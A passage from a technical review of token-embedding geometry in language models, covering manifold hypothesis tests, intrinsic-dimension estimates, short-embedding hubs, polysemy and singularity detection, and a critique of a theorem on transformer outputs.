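Finally, a sample cannot reveal bends smaller than the spacing between its points. Halving that spacing on a 14-dimensional shape would take 2¹⁴, or 16,384, times as many tokens, but a model's vocabulary has a fixed size.

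The visual method also cannot distinguish between two causes of a bend in the curve. The ball may have outgrown the reach, in which case the test should stop before the bend, or the token may be irregular, in which case the test should include it. Both bends in the curve for "$" count against a manifold only if the reach exceeds 4.0, which cannot be determined from the curve.

### Uneven spacing

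Counting tokens measures volume only if the tokens are spread about evenly. If they are not, the slope can change even on a very simple shape.

Suppose the tokens lie on a straight line and are ten times as dense beyond distance 1 from a given token as within it. The number of neighbours within distance r is proportional to 2r up to r = 1 and to 20r − 18 beyond that. On a log-log plot, the slope is 1 until r = 1, where it jumps to 10, then falls to 1.8 at r = 2 and 1.2 at r = 5. The space is still a line, with infinite reach and no singular point, but both tests would count the jump as a violation. Smoothing the change in density slightly would barely alter these numbers.

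The slope rule that the tests take from Theorem 1 fails in this example. The example is still consistent with the theorem, whose upper bound holds because the count never exceeds 20r.

A much smaller step would be enough in practice. If the density doubles at the radius of the 100th neighbour, the slope doubles there too, whatever the dimension. The slope is still 1.5 times its original value at the 200th neighbour and 1.1 times at the 1,000th, and it averages about 1.7 times the original over the 100 neighbours after the step. With 100 gaps in each window, the exact test described earlier gives a p-value below 0.001 when the slope changes by a factor of about 1.6, so a doubling in density would typically reach that threshold before any correction for multiple comparisons.

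The density doesn't have to change in every direction, because only the average over all directions matters. A cluster ten times as dense as its surroundings has the same effect as a doubling in every direction if it takes up a ninth of the directions. A gradual change, by contrast, has little effect. If the density doubled smoothly between the radius of the 10th neighbour and that of the 1,000th, the slope would be only 15 per cent higher. Raising the slope by 60 per cent would take a sixteenfold increase in density over the same radii.

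Sudden changes are plausible in a vocabulary because words come in groups. If a token is inside a tight group of related tokens, such as the months or a set of surnames, its curve would be steep until the ball contained the whole group and shallower afterwards. If a token is just outside the group, its curve would steepen when the ball reached the group. Neither arrangement requires a change of dimension. The first is a natural explanation for some of the 172 rejections without an increase in slope, and the second for some of the 23 with one.

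### Short embeddings near the origin

The clearest evidence of uneven spacing comes from Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*. Quemy found that a minority of tokens have short embeddings, meaning they lie unusually close to the origin, and that these distort the neighbourhoods of nearly all the others.

Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so two embeddings of typical length L lie about 1.41L apart. A very short embedding lies near the origin, so it is only about L from each of them. The short embeddings, which Quemy calls a hub, are therefore the nearest neighbours of almost every token, and they all lie at nearly the same distance from that token. A ball around a typical token contains almost no other embeddings until its radius approaches L, and then it takes in the whole hub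 at once, which gives a very steep slope.

Among nearly perpendicular embeddings, one that is 10 per cent shorter than the rest is 5 per cent closer to a typical token. That 5 per cent is far more than the difference in radius between the 10th and the 1,000th neighbour at the slopes reported for GPT-2. Even moderate differences in length can therefore affect the order of the neighbours at small radii more than differences in meaning do.

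Quemy checked this by running the released test program on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens, first with the full vocabulary and then without the shortest tenth of the embeddings.

| | Full vocabulary | Without the shortest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Median dimension, small radii | 507 | 41 |
| Tokens with a dimension above 300 | 82% | 0% |
| Median dimension, large radii | 46 | 57 |
| Rejections of the manifold hypothesis | 3 | 2 |

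The high dimensions at small radii disappear without the hub, and so does the drop in dimension from small to large radii. That drop suggested a fiber bundle with many small-scale dimensions, but in GPT-2 it seems to come mostly from differences in length.

Quemy also checked whether the shortest embeddings had the highest dimensions themselves, and they did not. A different estimator, based on each token's 20 nearest neighbours, gave a median dimension of only 14 for the shortest tenth. The longest embeddings had the most inflated estimates, with 54 per cent of the longest quarter above 300, compared with 4 per cent of the shortest quarter. Removing the hub lowered the estimate for 93.5 per cent of the remaining tokens.

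The number of rejections fell only from three to two, and Quemy concludes that the hub explains the high dimensions but not the rejected tokens. These counts are too small to support much of a conclusion, though. A count of 2 is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 0.2 to 7, and 4,000 regular tokens would give about 4 rejections at the 0.001 level by chance. Running both versions on all 50,257 tokens would be more informative, because the full list has 68 entries and readers could check whether "Xan" and "chemist" remain on it.

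The rerun also shows how much the results depend on the range of neighbours. Quemy used the program's default range instead of the paper's and found a median dimension of 46 at large radii, whereas Robinson and colleagues reported 14.

Token embeddings can differ in length because of how the model was trained. Developers pad the embedding matrix to a convenient size, and the extra rows, which never correspond to text, stay near their starting values. Other tokens are so rare that the model hardly learns them. A tool called Magikarp finds such tokens and confirms them by prompting the model. Of the 97 it confirmed in GPT-2, Quemy found 50 among the shortest tenth of embeddings, where about 10 would be expected by chance.

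Rarity doesn't fully explain why some embeddings are short. In seven of the models that Quemy examined, frequent tokens tend to have longer embeddings, but in GPT-2 they tend to have shorter ones (the correlation is −0.46). In two small Pythia models, training moved the short embeddings as far from their starting values as the others but left them short.

Scaling every embedding to length 1 removes these differences without deleting any tokens. In GPT-2, it lowered the median of Quemy's estimator from 52 to 24, as much as removing the hub did. Repeating the manifold and fiber bundle tests on scaled embeddings would be a quick check on every flagged token. But scaling could also hide a real singularity. If the directions of the embeddings form a smooth shape and their lengths go down to zero, the cloud is a cone, and the tip of a cone is usually a singular point. That point would be at the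 origin, though, so it would not explain a rejection at a token far from there.

### When distances are almost equal

High dimension makes the tests fragile even without a hub. At a slope of 14, the radius grows by 39 per cent as the number of neighbours grows from 10 to 1,000. At a slope of 389, the median for GPT-2 at small radii, it grows by only 1.2 per cent. A 1 per cent error in the radius would change the expected count by 15 per cent at a slope of 14 and multiply it by 48 at a slope of 389.

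As explained earlier, this doesn't matter for evenly scattered tokens, but it does when something other than the assumed shape affects the distances, even slightly. Suppose a cluster's members lie in random directions from its centre in 768 dimensions, each half as far from the centre as a given token is. The cluster is broad, but its members' distances from the token typically differ by only about 1.4 per cent. Measured from the token, the cluster is effectively a thin shell, and the count jumps when the ball reaches it. A loose group of related words can therefore cause an abrupt change in slope, whereas in two or three dimensions the group would have to be tight.

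Llemma's median dimension of 4,096 at small radii is probably an extreme case. *The structure of the token space for large language models* reports that each of the two Llemma tokens it plotted had about 100 nearest neighbours at the same distance, and that a typical Mistral token had about 150. Robinson, Dey and Sweet called the Llemma pattern a likely artifact, perhaps of rounding, and excluded the first 100 neighbours from their estimates. This gave a median dimension of 10.5 for tokens that contain no digits. The later paper's large-radius estimate of 11 is close to this, so the 4,096 most likely describes the neighbours that the earlier paper excluded.

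Rounding is not an obvious cause, because it would normally scatter distances slightly and would make them equal only if it made many embeddings identical. A hub explains the pattern more directly. If 100 embeddings were a tenth as long as the typical one and pointed in random directions, their distances from any other token would differ by about 0.16 per cent, and the slope across the group would be about 550. For the slope to reach 4,096, the 100 embeddings would have to be about 75 times shorter than the typical one, or identical to one another.

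Quemy did not examine Llemma or Mistral, so this remains a guess. The hub could be a group of non-printing characters, which Robinson, Dey and Sweet found in a small region of unusually low dimension in both models. The short GPT-2 embeddings also had low dimensions. Listing the 100 nearest neighbours of a few hundred Llemma tokens would settle the question, because if there is a hub, the same tokens will appear on nearly every list.

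The earlier paper's finding of negative curvature is open to a similar objection. Robinson, Dey and Sweet inferred it from curves that bend upwards, with a median curvature of −169 for Llemma's tokens without digits and about −5,000 for Mistral's. Tokens that get denser with distance would bend the curves in the same way. Negative curvature that enlarges a ball's volume by 10 per cent raises the slope by only about 0.2, in any number of dimensions. The method was also unreliable in a simple test on a flat disc of radius one half. The true curvature there is zero, but a quarter of the estimates were below −65 and another quarter were above 117.

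### Does the dimension vary too much for one manifold?

The argument from varying dimension, which Robinson and colleagues use against all four vocabularies, does not depend on p-values. Curry and colleagues state it generally, saying that the manifold hypothesis fails if the dimension estimates don't cluster tightly around a single whole number.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that each layer of a model has a smooth, connected manifold whose dimension is the same everywhere and far smaller than the number of coordinates, and that the token embeddings lie on the first of these manifolds. If the dimension varied across a vocabulary, that assumption would be false even if no token were singular.

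Sampling error alone cannot explain the variation in GPT-2's dimension estimates. With 40 neighbours per token, estimates for a 14-dimensional space would have a standard deviation of about 16 per cent, and half of them would fall between 12.5 and 15.5. The middle half of GPT-2's estimates at large radii runs from 8 to 32. Robinson, Dey and Sweet also found a modest spread when they tried their method on known shapes. On an ordinary sphere, with straight-line distances, half the estimates were between 1.75 and 2.09.

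Uneven spacing can explain much more, especially at small radii. In the earlier paper, GPT-2 tokens that contain digits had a median estimated dimension of 15.8, against 498 for the rest. The digit tokens lie mostly together in one region. If they are closer to each other than to the hub, their nearest neighbours are other digit tokens, and the hub does not inflate their estimates. Most other tokens are closer to the hub than to other tokens, so it inflates theirs. Two groups with the same dimension could therefore have estimates this different, which makes the gap weaker evidence of two different kinds of space than it appears to be.

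Quemy divided the vocabularies into cells of at most 800 tokens and found that dimension varied little between cells. In GPT-2, the middle half of the cells had dimensions between 11 and 12, even with the hub included. In all eleven models in the main comparison, removing the shortest tenth brought the typical cell to within about 10 per cent of the figure for the whole vocabulary. These results are evidence against large regions of different dimension. They can't rule out small ones, because each estimate averages over hundreds of tokens and because the method underestimated dimensions above about 15 on artificial data.

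Even real variation in dimension would not require a singularity if the vocabulary consists of separate pieces. A flat sheet and a separate line together form a manifold by the definition used here, although some textbooks require every piece to have the same dimension. Robinson and colleagues report that most of the models have isolated tokens, which have dimension zero, and infer that the space of tokens is disconnected. That inference weakens their global argument, which works only if the dimension varies within one connected piece.

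Robinson, Dey and Sweet tried to show this. They drew GPT-2's vocabulary as a flat map using t-SNE, a method designed to keep close neighbours together, and found an abrupt change of dimension along a line through the largest connected area. But, as they acknowledge, tokens that are close on such a map can be far apart in the original space, so an area that looks connected may consist of several pieces. One could check this in all 768 dimensions by linking every pair of tokens closer than some fixed distance and seeing whether high-dimensional and low-dimensional tokens end up in the same linked group. The check would have to leave out the hub, because it is close enough to most tokens to link nearly everything.

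Some recent work has responded by weakening the hypothesis. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that token embeddings often fail manifold and fiber bundle models, and assumes only that a smooth manifold approximates the data within each sufficiently small neighbourhood of related meanings. *A theory of stratification learning* (Aamari and Berenfeld, 2024) allows a mixture of manifolds of different dimensions and gives an algorithm for recovering them from a sample. Both approaches allow the dimension to vary between neighbourhoods. A confirmed junction at a single token would contradict the first paper's local assumption, but a mixture of manifolds could include it as a place where two manifolds meet.

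## Do other measurements of embeddings agree?

Other measurements agree with the tests that a vocabulary's embeddings usually have a dimension far below their number of coordinates. They do not confirm that any particular token is singular, because most of them only estimate dimension, and a space can have a low dimension without being a manifold. The most direct argument for singular points comes from a 2020 study of words with several meanings, but the singular points it describes would barely change the neighbour counts that the tests use.

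### The 2024 estimates

The tests grew out of *The structure of the token space for large language models*, which estimated a dimension and a curvature at every token of GPT-2, Llemma 7B and Mistral 7B. Robinson, Dey and Sweet concluded that each vocabulary is a stratified space, made of pieces of different dimension, and that each piece has strongly negative curvature. They did not run hypothesis tests at individual tokens.

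Their estimates start from Gray's formula, which in logarithms reads

log V = log K + d log r − Ric · r² / (6(d + 2)) + …

The straight-line fit described earlier gives K and d. The researchers then attribute the difference between the line and the data at each radius to the curvature term, solve for Ric, and average the results. To check the method, they tested it on an artificial space made by joining a circle, a disc and a solid ball. The estimated dimensions were close to the correct values of 1, 2 and 3.

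For the language models, they separated tokens that contain a digit from the rest.

| Model and group | Tokens | Median dimension | Middle half | Median curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no digits | 48,563 | 498 | 384 to 566 | −63 |
| GPT-2, digits | 1,694 | 15.8 | 10.7 to 22.1 | −2.4 |
| Llemma 7B, no digits | 31,972 | 10.5 | 9.4 to 11.2 | −169 |
| Llemma 7B, digits | 44 | 6.8 | 4.9 to 9.1 | −170 |
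| Mistral 7B, no digits | 31,985 | 5.6 | 5.1 to 6.1 | −5,036 |
| Mistral 7B, digits | 31 | 2.8 | 0.5 to 5.2 | −5,693 |

GPT-2 looks very different from the other two models, but much of the difference comes from where the counting starts. Robinson, Dey and Sweet skipped the nearest 100 or so neighbours in Llemma and about 150 in Mistral, but started at the 10th in GPT-2. Their GPT-2 figure is therefore comparable with the later small-radius median, while their Llemma and Mistral figures are comparable with the later large-radius ones. They inferred that Llemma and Mistral overfit, because the embedding space has far more coordinates than are needed to represent the tokens, and that only parts of GPT-2 do. At large radii, GPT-2's median dimension is 14 out of 768, so the same reasoning would apply to nearly all of GPT-2.

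The curvatures are not comparable between models either, because curvature has units of one over length squared. Multiplying every embedding by 10 would divide the curvature by 100 without changing the shape. Mistral's median curvature is about 30 times Llemma's, a ratio that could arise just from Mistral's embeddings being 5.5 times shorter.

They also suggest that GPT-2's digit tokens form a manifold by themselves, because their dimensions are relatively uniform, and they use this to explain the model's poor arithmetic. The interquartile range of the dimensions is only 11 for the digit tokens, compared with 182 for the other tokens. But the digit tokens' dimensions vary more proportionally, since their upper quartile is 2.1 times the lower one, compared with 1.5 times for the other tokens.

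A further claim is that nearly half of the digit tokens in Llemma and Mistral are isolated points with dimension 0. The quartiles in the table contradict this for Llemma, where three quarters of the digit tokens have a dimension of at least 4.9. A slope near zero is also an odd sign of isolation, because a token far from all the others is at nearly the same distance from each of them, which makes the slope steep. At Mistral's lower quartile of 0.51, the radius must grow about 90-fold for the count to grow tenfold. Such a token must belong to a very tight group that is far from everything else. The vocabulary may still consist of separate pieces, but they would be clusters, not single tokens.

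### One dimension for a whole vocabulary

Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki (2025), in *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings*, estimated a single dimension for each vocabulary. They used an older method by Levina and Bickel, which needs only the distances r₁ to r₅ from a token to its five nearest neighbours. The estimate for one token is

d = 4 / (ln(r₅/r₁) + ln(r₅/r₂) + ln(r₅/r₃) + ln(r₅/r₄)).

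If the fifth neighbour is hardly farther away than the others, the logarithms are small and the estimated dimension is large. The estimate uses the same growth law as the tests, but with 5 neighbours instead of hundreds. Kataiwa and colleagues then took the harmonic mean of the tokens' estimates, which is one divided by the average of their reciprocals.

They began with three older sets of word embeddings, each with 300 coordinates. The estimated dimension was about 25 for Word2Vec and GloVe and 13 for FastText. The method gave 130 for random points in 300 dimensions, so it greatly underestimates high dimensions. The gap between 25 and 130 still shows that the words have much more structure than random points.

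They then measured Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI trained on the same data at different sizes. The estimate rose from 27 at 160 million parameters to 122 at 12 billion. Quemy reproduced these values, then removed the shortest tenth of the embeddings, which form the hub described in the previous section.

| Pythia model | Coordinates | Dimension, all tokens | Dimension without the shortest tenth |
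|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 768 | 27 | 10 |
| 410M | 1,024 | 25 | 9.5 |
| 1.4B | 2,048 | 32 | 9.9 |
| 2.8B | 2,560 | 34 | 10 |
| 6.9B | 4,096 | 78 | 15 |
| 12B | 5,120 | 122 | 17 |

Most of the growth in the estimates disappears. Removing a random tenth of the tokens instead raised the estimates slightly, so the fall isn't caused by having fewer tokens. Putting back a random quarter of the removed embeddings raised the 160M model's estimate from 10 to 26, almost its original value. The hub also becomes more extreme in the largest models. In the 160M model, the 1st-percentile embedding length is 84 per cent of the median, but in the 12B model it is only 46 per cent.

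Quemy found the same effect in several recent models. The estimate fell from 754 to 74 for Qwen 3.8-27B, from 63 to 20 for Kimi K3 and from 25 to 14 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Scaling every embedding to length 1 usually worked as well as removing the hub, but for GLM-4.7 it raised the estimate from 71 to 90. That model has 485 embeddings of almost zero length that point the same way, so scaling moves them to a single point. Anyone who repeats the manifold tests on scaled embeddings should check for such groups first.

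There are now four published estimates of the dimension of Pythia 6.9B's token embedding matrix. Robinson and colleagues report medians of 108 at small radii and 5 at large radii, Kataiwa and colleagues report 78, and Quemy reports 15. The estimates differ because of the choice of neighbours, the treatment of the hub and the way of averaging, so a single figure is hard to interpret without knowing these choices.

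These figures don't settle whether the vocabulary is a manifold. Kataiwa and colleagues write that their low estimates support the manifold hypothesis, but the estimates support only the part about low dimension. The lollipop from earlier has a dimension of at most 2 everywhere and is not a manifold. An average can also hide pieces of different dimension. If half the tokens had dimension 5 and half had dimension 50, the harmonic mean would be about 9. Since the tests flag about one token in 800, removing every flagged token would hardly change the average. The low estimates are therefore compatible with the test results, even though Kataiwa and colleagues assume the smooth shape that the tests are meant to check.

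Their last experiment appears to independently support the estimated dimension of 24.95. They fine-tuned the embedding matrix of Pythia 410M with LoRA, which restricts the change in a matrix to a chosen rank, the number of independent directions the change can use. They tried ranks from 8 to 128, and prediction improved sharply around rank 25.

This match is probably a coincidence, because the estimated dimension is 9.5 without the hub. There is also no strong geometric reason to expect a match, because rank counts flat directions, while intrinsic dimension allows for bending. A curve has dimension 1 but can twist through all 1,024 coordinates. The rank in the experiment is also the rank of the change to the embeddings, not of the embeddings.

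### Geometry that models share

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models of different sizes arrange their tokens in the same way. It compares models within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, where all models in a family have the same tokens.

To compare the overall arrangement of embeddings, they drew the same 20,000 tokens from each model, measured the angle between every pair, and correlated the angles between models. Most correlations were high, but the exceptions included the larger Llama 3 models, which use separate matrices for reading tokens and predicting them. Their prediction matrices agreed with the other models' matrices, but their input matrices did not. The manifold tests use input matrices, and Pythia also has separate input and prediction matrices, so a singular point in one model's input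 matrix may have no counterpart in another's.

To compare the local arrangement of tokens across models, they used locally linear embedding, which writes each token as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours. If a token has the same neighbours with the same weights in two models, its surroundings have the same shape in both. For most tokens the weights were very similar. The method was designed for smooth surfaces, but agreement does not require smoothness, because two copies of a shape that isn't smooth, such as a lollipop, would agree just as well.

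They also defined a dimension for each token as the number of principal components needed to account for 95 per cent of the variance among its 1,200 nearest neighbours. In GPT-2 medium, whose embeddings have 1,024 coordinates, the dimensions they list range from 508 for the token "56" to 635 for "oit", compared with 611 for random points.

Lee and colleagues take this as a sign of a lower-dimensional manifold, but the evidence is weak. Even the figure for "56" is only 17 per cent below the figure for random points, and some tokens have higher figures than random points do. Lee and colleagues warn that the absolute values depend on the settings. The method also counts flat directions, so it would give a high figure for a low-dimensional shape that bends a lot.

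The order of the tokens is more informative. The two tokens with the lowest values on the list are the numbers "56" and "450", and GPT-2's digit tokens also had the lowest dimensions in the 2024 estimates. Two quite different methods therefore both place numbers in an unusually low-dimensional part of GPT-2's vocabulary. Tokens with low values also tended to have neighbours with related meanings, such as other car makers for "Nissan", while the neighbours of "oit" were a jumble of fragments.

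An easy check would be to compare the flagged tokens across the four GPT-2 models, which have the same vocabulary and, according to Lee and colleagues, similar neighbourhoods. If a singular point reflects how English works or how GPT-2's training text uses a word, the tests should flag some of the same tokens in all four sizes. Two random lists of 68 tokens would share about 0.09 tokens on average, so even two or three shared tokens would be strong evidence against chance. Shared tokens could still come from clusters or uneven spacing, which the models may have in common.

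### Words with several meanings

The leading explanation for singular tokens is that some words have several meanings. Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020) developed this idea in *Topology of Word Embeddings* for static word embeddings, which, like token embeddings, ignore context. For example, the vector for "mole" should be close to those for "birthmark" and "counterspy", but those two should not be close to each other. They imagine a smooth space with one point for every meaning, in which the meanings of "mole" lie far apart. A static embedding gives the word only one point, so all its meanings must be glued together there. They call the result a pinched manifold. Removing the glued point, like removing the lollipop's junction, would leave separate pieces, here one for each meaning.

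They turned this idea into a score for each word:

1. Scale all word vectors to length 1.
2. Find the word's 50 nearest neighbours, leaving out the word itself.
3. Keep only the direction from the word to each neighbour, which places the neighbours on a sphere around it.
4. Join neighbours into groups by gradually raising the distance at which two of them count as connected, and record the distance at each merger.
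5. Add up the 49 merger distances, apart from a constant factor.

The researchers trained embeddings on 65 million words of text and compared the scores with the number of meanings people had found for each of 100 nouns and verbs. The correlation was 0.424, but with only 100 words, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.57. Common words tend to have more meanings, but word frequency probably doesn't explain the result, because its correlation with the score was almost zero.

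The relationship nearly vanished across the 62,049 words with an entry in WordNet, a dictionary database. The correlation between the score and the number of listed meanings was 0.085, so the score accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation. Jakubowski and colleagues expected a weaker result because their text was too small to give good vectors for most words and WordNet makes very fine distinctions between meanings. But the best neighbourhood size also changed. With 10 neighbours, the correlation was zero on the 100 words but reached its highest value, 0.122, on WordNet.

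The score may measure how scattered a word's neighbours are, rather than how many separate pieces they form. If the neighbours form two tight groups, as the theory predicts for a word with two meanings, 48 of the 49 mergers happen at short distances and the total is low. If they are scattered in all directions, every merger happens at a long distance and the total is high. The score therefore rises with scatter, even when there is only one group. In the examples Jakubowski and colleagues list, it runs from 26.7 for "reap", with two meanings, to 29.0 for "house", with 14. They describe their way of summing up the mergers as crude.

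In their second experiment, they sorted occurrences of the 100 words by meaning. They clustered each word's nearest neighbours, then assigned each occurrence to the cluster that shared the most words with the surrounding text. By their combined measure, this simple method came second among the published systems they compared, which is decent evidence that a word's neighbours form groups by meaning. But a smooth space with uneven spacing can also have such groups, so they do not require a singular point.

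### Would the tests notice a pinch?

A pinch of this kind would be hard to detect by counting neighbours. Suppose a word has two meanings, each on its own flat 14-dimensional sheet, and the sheets meet at right angles at the word. A ball of any radius around the word contains twice as many tokens as it would with one sheet, so the slope stays at 14 and the test rejects neither hypothesis. Around a nearby token, the slope rises to at most 14.6, as with the folded sheet in the previous section. With four sheets, as for "mole", it would reach 15.4.

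The slope changes noticeably if the sheets have different dimensions. If a 5-dimensional sheet and a 14-dimensional one meet at a word, the slope there can rise from 5 towards 14. The polysemy explanation therefore predicts increases in slope, which count as fiber bundle rejections, but it does not naturally explain the other 172 flagged tokens.

Robinson and colleagues do apply the explanation to their fiber bundle rejections. They note that "affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb, with different meanings. They add that "aunder" becomes "launder", which can refer to clothes or money, and that "wins" can be a noun, a verb or the start of "winsome".

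These examples are evidence only if such tokens are rarer among the unflagged ones, and Robinson and colleagues don't report how common they are there. They are probably common, because English uses many nouns as verbs. "Bank", "light", "run" and "spring" each have very different meanings, and none of them is on GPT-2's list. The criterion for fragments excludes even less, since a fragment qualifies if adding letters to it can produce words with different meanings or grammatical roles. "Xan" would qualify because it begins both "Xanax" and "Xanadu", and so would most other short fragments.

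Twelve of the 23 fiber bundle rejections are complete English words. Eight of these can play two grammatical roles ("affect", "monitor", "wins", "swat", "Mesh", "Insert", "Malaysian" and "Palestinian"), and the other four are "laughable", "nuance", "donor" and "Thankfully". Eight out of twelve is compatible with a share of anywhere from 35 to 90 per cent among all English words in the vocabulary, so the flagged words would not be unusual if half of all word tokens had two roles.

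A fair check would count the WordNet meanings of every complete word in GPT-2's vocabulary and compare the flagged words with unflagged ones of similar frequency. For fragments, raters could judge how ambiguous each one is in a mixed list, without knowing which the tests had flagged. If 60 per cent of the vocabulary met a definition of ambiguity, about 72 per cent of GPT-2's 68 flagged tokens would have to meet it for the difference to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

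### Other tests for singular points

A different singularity test could show whether which tokens are flagged depends on the method. The candidate tests need different inputs, and none appears to have been run on a language model's token embeddings.

The test of Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2016) cannot assess a single token such as "Xan", because it lacks key constants and gives only one answer for a whole vocabulary.

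*HADES* (Lim, Oberhauser and Nanda, 2023) does test each point, using the fact that a small enough piece of a smooth manifold looks like a flat disc. It collects the point's neighbours within a chosen radius and uses principal component analysis to project them onto the fewest dimensions that keep enough of the variance. It then measures how much the projected points differ from an even spread over a disc of that dimension and converts the difference into a p-value. Where two surfaces cross, the neighbours span more dimensions than they fill, so they don't cover the disc evenly.

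HADES uses the directions of the neighbours as well as their distances, so in principle it could detect a pinch that leaves the neighbour count unchanged. Lim and colleagues prove that it works with high probability on two smooth manifolds of equal dimension that cross at a clear angle, given a large enough, evenly spread sample. The guarantee covers points very close to the crossing and points well away from it, but not those in between.

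They also tested HADES on data with known singular points. One set consists of 6,040 possible shapes of the ring molecule cyclo-octane, each described by 24 coordinates. Earlier work had found that these shapes form a sphere and a Klein bottle that meet in two circles. HADES found both circles in five seconds.

HADES would be much harder to apply to token embeddings, because it would first have to flatten each neighbourhood into a few dimensions. In GPT-2 medium, Lee and colleagues needed more than 500 directions to keep 95 per cent of the variance among 1,200 neighbours. HADES keeps 70 to 90 per cent by default, which would take fewer directions, but probably still far too many for 1,200 points to fill a disc evenly. HADES also searches for the radius at which the estimated dimension stops changing, and in GPT-2 the dimension falls from hundreds to about 14 over the range that the manifold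 tests cover.

HADES would also share some weaknesses of neighbour counting. It treats the edge of a solid ball as singular, so it can't tell an edge from a junction. Its null hypothesis is that points are evenly spread, so clusters and hubs could also cause a rejection. When Lim and colleagues ran it on images of handwritten digits, the images it rated most singular were oddly written, which they attribute to a lack of similar images nearby. A rejection by HADES at "clojure" would be useful support, but uneven spacing could still explain it.

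HADES scores a whole data set in a way that would be easy to reuse here. Lim and colleagues divide the number of p-values below a threshold by the number expected by chance, then take the largest such ratio over several thresholds. In their simulations with 8,000 points, this score perfectly separated spaces with singular points from manifolds. For GPT-2, the ratio at the 0.001 level is about 1.4, if the published p-values are not corrected for vocabulary size. The simulations proposed earlier would show how large a ratio is normal.

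Von Rohrscheidt and Rieck take a topological approach in *Topological Singularity Detection at Multiple Scales*. Detectors of this kind use a thin shell of points around each point. On a d-dimensional manifold, the shell should have the topology of a (d − 1)-dimensional sphere. Persistent homology, which finds holes and connected pieces in a cloud of points, can check whether it does. This test is closer to the definition of a manifold than a test for a change in slope, and it does not require the points to be evenly spread.

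Computing time is the obstacle to a topological test. Lim and colleagues calculate that the number of steps for k neighbours on a d-dimensional manifold grows like k to the power 3d + 3, which is about 10⁹⁰ steps for 100 neighbours and a dimension of 14. For this reason, Robinson, Dey and Sweet counted neighbours instead. A topological test could still be practical if it checked only whether a token's neighbours fall into separate groups, as the word-embedding study did. A researcher could run that check on all 195 flagged tokens and a matched sample of unflagged ones.

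## Would a singularity among the tokens carry over to the model's output?

Robinson and colleagues argue that a singularity among the tokens would carry over to the model's output. Their Theorem 2 gives conditions under which almost any model turns different token sequences into different outputs, so that the outputs have the same shape as the inputs, including any singular points. The theorem is false as stated, although a version for shorter prompts is probably true. Neither version implies that the model's answers are unstable, because a shape can keep its singular points while every distance within it shrinks.

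### Theorem 2

A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. A transformer, which is a stack of layers, converts the embeddings in the window into a probability for every possible next token, and the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Robinson and colleagues describe the new token then entering the window at one end and the oldest leaving at the other.

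Theorem 2 uses these quantities:

- ℓ, the number of coordinates in an embedding
- w, the number of tokens in the window, which is also the length of the prompt
- m, the number of output tokens that an observer collects
- T, the space of tokens, and Tʷ, the space of all sequences of w tokens
- Z, a "bounding manifold" that contains T, and d, its dimension

If m is greater than 2wd/ℓ and no greater than w, then a generic transformer gives a topological embedding of Tʷ into the output. A topological embedding is a one-to-one map that is continuous in both directions, so it can bend and stretch a shape but not tear it or glue parts of it together. The lollipop from earlier would be distorted but keep its junction. "Output" here means the numbers the model computes for the m tokens, such as their probabilities. The text alone could not reproduce a continuous shape, because there are only finitely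 many texts of m tokens.

"Generic" also has a technical meaning. A generic property holds on a residual set of functions, which is an intersection of countably many open, dense sets. A function in an open set stays in it after any small enough change, and a function outside a dense set can be moved into it by an arbitrarily small change.

### Why enough measurements keep prompts apart

Theorem 2 builds on a result in *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*, where Robinson, Dey and Kushner study prompts that differ only in their last token. An observer collects m output tokens and takes several measurements of each. Let k be the smaller of the number of measurements per token and the number of embedding coordinates, and let n be the window length. If 2d < mk ≤ nk, then for generic choices of the measurements and the transformer, the map from Z to the measurements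 is smooth and one-to-one, and its derivative has full rank everywhere. If Z is also compact, the map is an embedding.

The factor of 2 appears because a collision involves two points. A closed curve drawn on a page may cross itself, and nudging the curve moves the crossing without removing it. A crossing requires two positions on the curve (two free numbers) to agree in two coordinates (two equations), so isolated solutions are normal. In three dimensions, the same two numbers must satisfy three equations, and almost any nudge separates the strands. Two points on a d-dimensional manifold have 2d free numbers, and the measurements impose mk equations, so collisions generically disappear when 2d is less than mk.

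Requiring m to be at most n keeps the varying token in the window. That token starts at the end of the window and moves one place towards the front with each output, so it has left after n outputs. Using successive outputs follows an idea that Floris Takens applied to dynamical systems in 1981, that several measurements over time can reveal a hidden state that a single measurement cannot.

In Theorem 2, all w tokens of the prompt vary, so the sequences fill a space of dimension wd instead of d. The condition 2d < mℓ then becomes 2wd < mℓ, or equivalently m > 2wd/ℓ.

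### What the count leaves out

This larger count doesn't account for the oldest tokens leaving the window almost immediately. If two prompts of length w differ only in their first token, that token is gone after one output. If the first outputs agree, the two windows then have the same contents, or at least the same probabilities for them, so every later output agrees as well. So only the ℓ numbers in the first output can distinguish the two prompts.

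Such a pair of prompts has (w + 1)d free numbers, 2d for the two first tokens and (w − 1)d for the tokens they share. When this is at least ℓ, some transformers merge some of these pairs and still do so after any small change. For Mistral 7B, with the lowest dimension that Robinson and colleagues use, (w + 1)d is 4,097 × 6, or 24,582, and ℓ is 4,096.

The problem arises even in a small case, where ℓ is 3, w is 2, m is 2 and Z is a closed loop, so d is 1. The conditions of Theorem 2 hold, because 2wd/ℓ is 1.33. For each choice of the second token, the first output traces a loop in three-dimensional space as the first token runs around Z, and changing the second token moves this loop. Suppose the loop is unknotted for one second token and knotted for another. Somewhere in between, it must pass through itself (unless the knot shrinks to a point, which does not happen generically), and there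 two different prompts have identical outputs. Any slightly altered transformer has the same knots, so it also gives two prompts identical outputs. The transformers without collisions are therefore not dense.

Requiring prompts to leave room in the context window should fix the theorem. If a prompt of 2,048 tokens sits in a window of 4,096, its first token stays in the window for 2,049 outputs, and each output adds ℓ equations. With d = 48, Mistral would then need 49 output tokens, because the number must exceed 2 × 2,048 × 48 / 4,096 = 48. A full proof would have to cover prompts in which every token varies, but the equation count no longer has an obvious gap.

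### The bounding dimension

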